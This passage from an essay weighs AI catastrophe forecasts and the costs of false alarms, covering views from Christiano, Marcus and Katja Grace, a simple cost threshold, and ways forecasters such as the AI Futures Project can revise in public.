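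People also doubt forecasts for reasons that have little to do with the forecasters' records. The philosopher Carissa Véliz writes in her book *Prophecy*, quoted in The Irish Times, that the estimates vary so much that people can learn little about the world from them. Wennerberg blames the researchers' tone. He argues that someone who really believed humanity might die next year would be frantic, but AI researchers publish charts and carefully qualified posts, so people doubt that they mean it. His explanation is plausible but untested, and people might find a frantic researcher more sincere but be less likely to think the researcher is right.

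In November 2026 Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, said there was a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones calls this an outlier even among people who fear AI. If neither has happened by May 2027, the forecast may look like a false alarm, but how much that should count against him depends on the probability he had in mind. If he meant 5%, six uneventful months would favour a forecaster who had ruled out both events over him by only 1.05 to 1. If he meant 40%, the ratio would be 1.7 to 1. He gave no number in that remark, so his critics can assume a high one and his supporters a low one.

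### Do premature warnings do harm?

Gary Marcus thinks false alarms about artificial general intelligence (AGI) have already done harm. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who said AGI was close gave AI companies free publicity and made them rich. He thinks they also helped convince the White House that the technology was vital to the nation, and that this encouraged the Pentagon to demand it for uses it was too unreliable for. He fears that when AGI does arrive, nobody will listen to warnings about it.

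Marcus's fear that nobody will listen is about people who stop believing forecasts after false alarms. The rest of his case is about people who believed the forecast and drew the wrong conclusion, racing to get the technology when the forecasters wanted them to slow down. A better forecasting record would not prevent that, and might make it worse. Marcus offers little evidence that the warnings caused the race, since the companies were making the same promises themselves. His case that the timelines were absurd is also weaker now. It rests on a list of AI's weaknesses from the summer of 2025, including poor reasoning, and AI has since solved famous problems in mathematics.

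Katja Grace defends early warnings on her blog, worldspiritsockpuppet. She writes that if losing the flock is a hundred times worse than a needless alarm, up to 99 false alarms are worth it to stop one wolf. People have asked her whether AI safety researchers "cried wolf" over some earlier GPT model. She didn't know of any who had and was tempted to say so, but she came to think that she would be conceding that even one unfulfilled warning is shameful. People who believe that, she argues, will save their only warning until the danger is undeniable. Studies by Caviola and colleagues suggest that she is right about the fear of giving a warning that goes unfulfilled.

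Grace sees the obvious problem, which is that nobody should be able to excuse an endless series of alarms by saying that each was only a small chance. There is also a cost that her sum leaves out. Let *C* be the cost of the precautions, *L* the loss they would prevent, and *k* the harm a false alarm does by making people less likely to heed the next warning. A warning is then worth giving if

$$p>\frac{C+k}{L+k}$$

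With *C* = 1 and *L* = 100, the threshold is 1% if false alarms do no harm to trust (*k* = 0). It rises to 2% if *k* is 1, and to 4.8% if *k* is 4. Much of the disagreement about false alarms is about the size of *k*. The tornado studies suggest that it may be above zero for frequent local warnings, but they disagree, and nobody has measured it for AI. Even with a threshold of 4.8%, no catastrophe would follow about 19 out of 20 justified warnings.

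### Ways to revise in public

Forecasters can make their revisions easier to judge by dating and keeping every version. Rode and Fischbeck had to gather old forecasts themselves to show that the predicted climate apocalypse had stayed about 20 years away for half a century. The AI Futures Project lists its updates by date, so anyone can see how much its members' forecasts have changed. One update, from April 2026, has the subtitle "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and another corrects misunderstandings of the earlier changes.

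The November revision also explains the change, naming the METR report as the biggest influence. It compares several methods, whose median dates run from February 2027 to mid-2028. The group looked for explanations of why the old model failed, without reaching a firm conclusion, and asked readers to point out mistakes. In 2025 two of the forecasters paid a critic $500 for finding some. The group published the revision in a hurry because it thought the subject was urgent, and it warned that the modelling might contain errors. If the technology were developing more slowly, the group could have waited for OpenAI's data.

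Published scores are the hardest to do well, because someone has to decide what to count. In its first review, the AI Futures Project estimated that progress was at about 65% of the pace in its scenario. A critic replied on Second Thoughts that the speed-up from AI, arguably the most important prediction, was at only 17% of its predicted level by the group's own estimate. Independent scorers who choose the measures in advance would leave less room for such disputes.

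A forecaster of unlikely events could publish a running total of the probabilities they have assigned, next to the number of those events that have happened. Forty warnings of 5% add up to two expected disasters. If none has happened, the forecaster may be exaggerating, but an accurate forecaster would also see none about 13% of the time. The total would also expose anyone who gave hundreds of low-probability warnings and was never right.

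Rode and Fischbeck advise forecasters to begin with regular short-term predictions and stated uncertainties, so that people can learn how far to trust them before hearing a large claim. This probably helps credibility, though a good short-term record doesn't guarantee skill at judging catastrophes.
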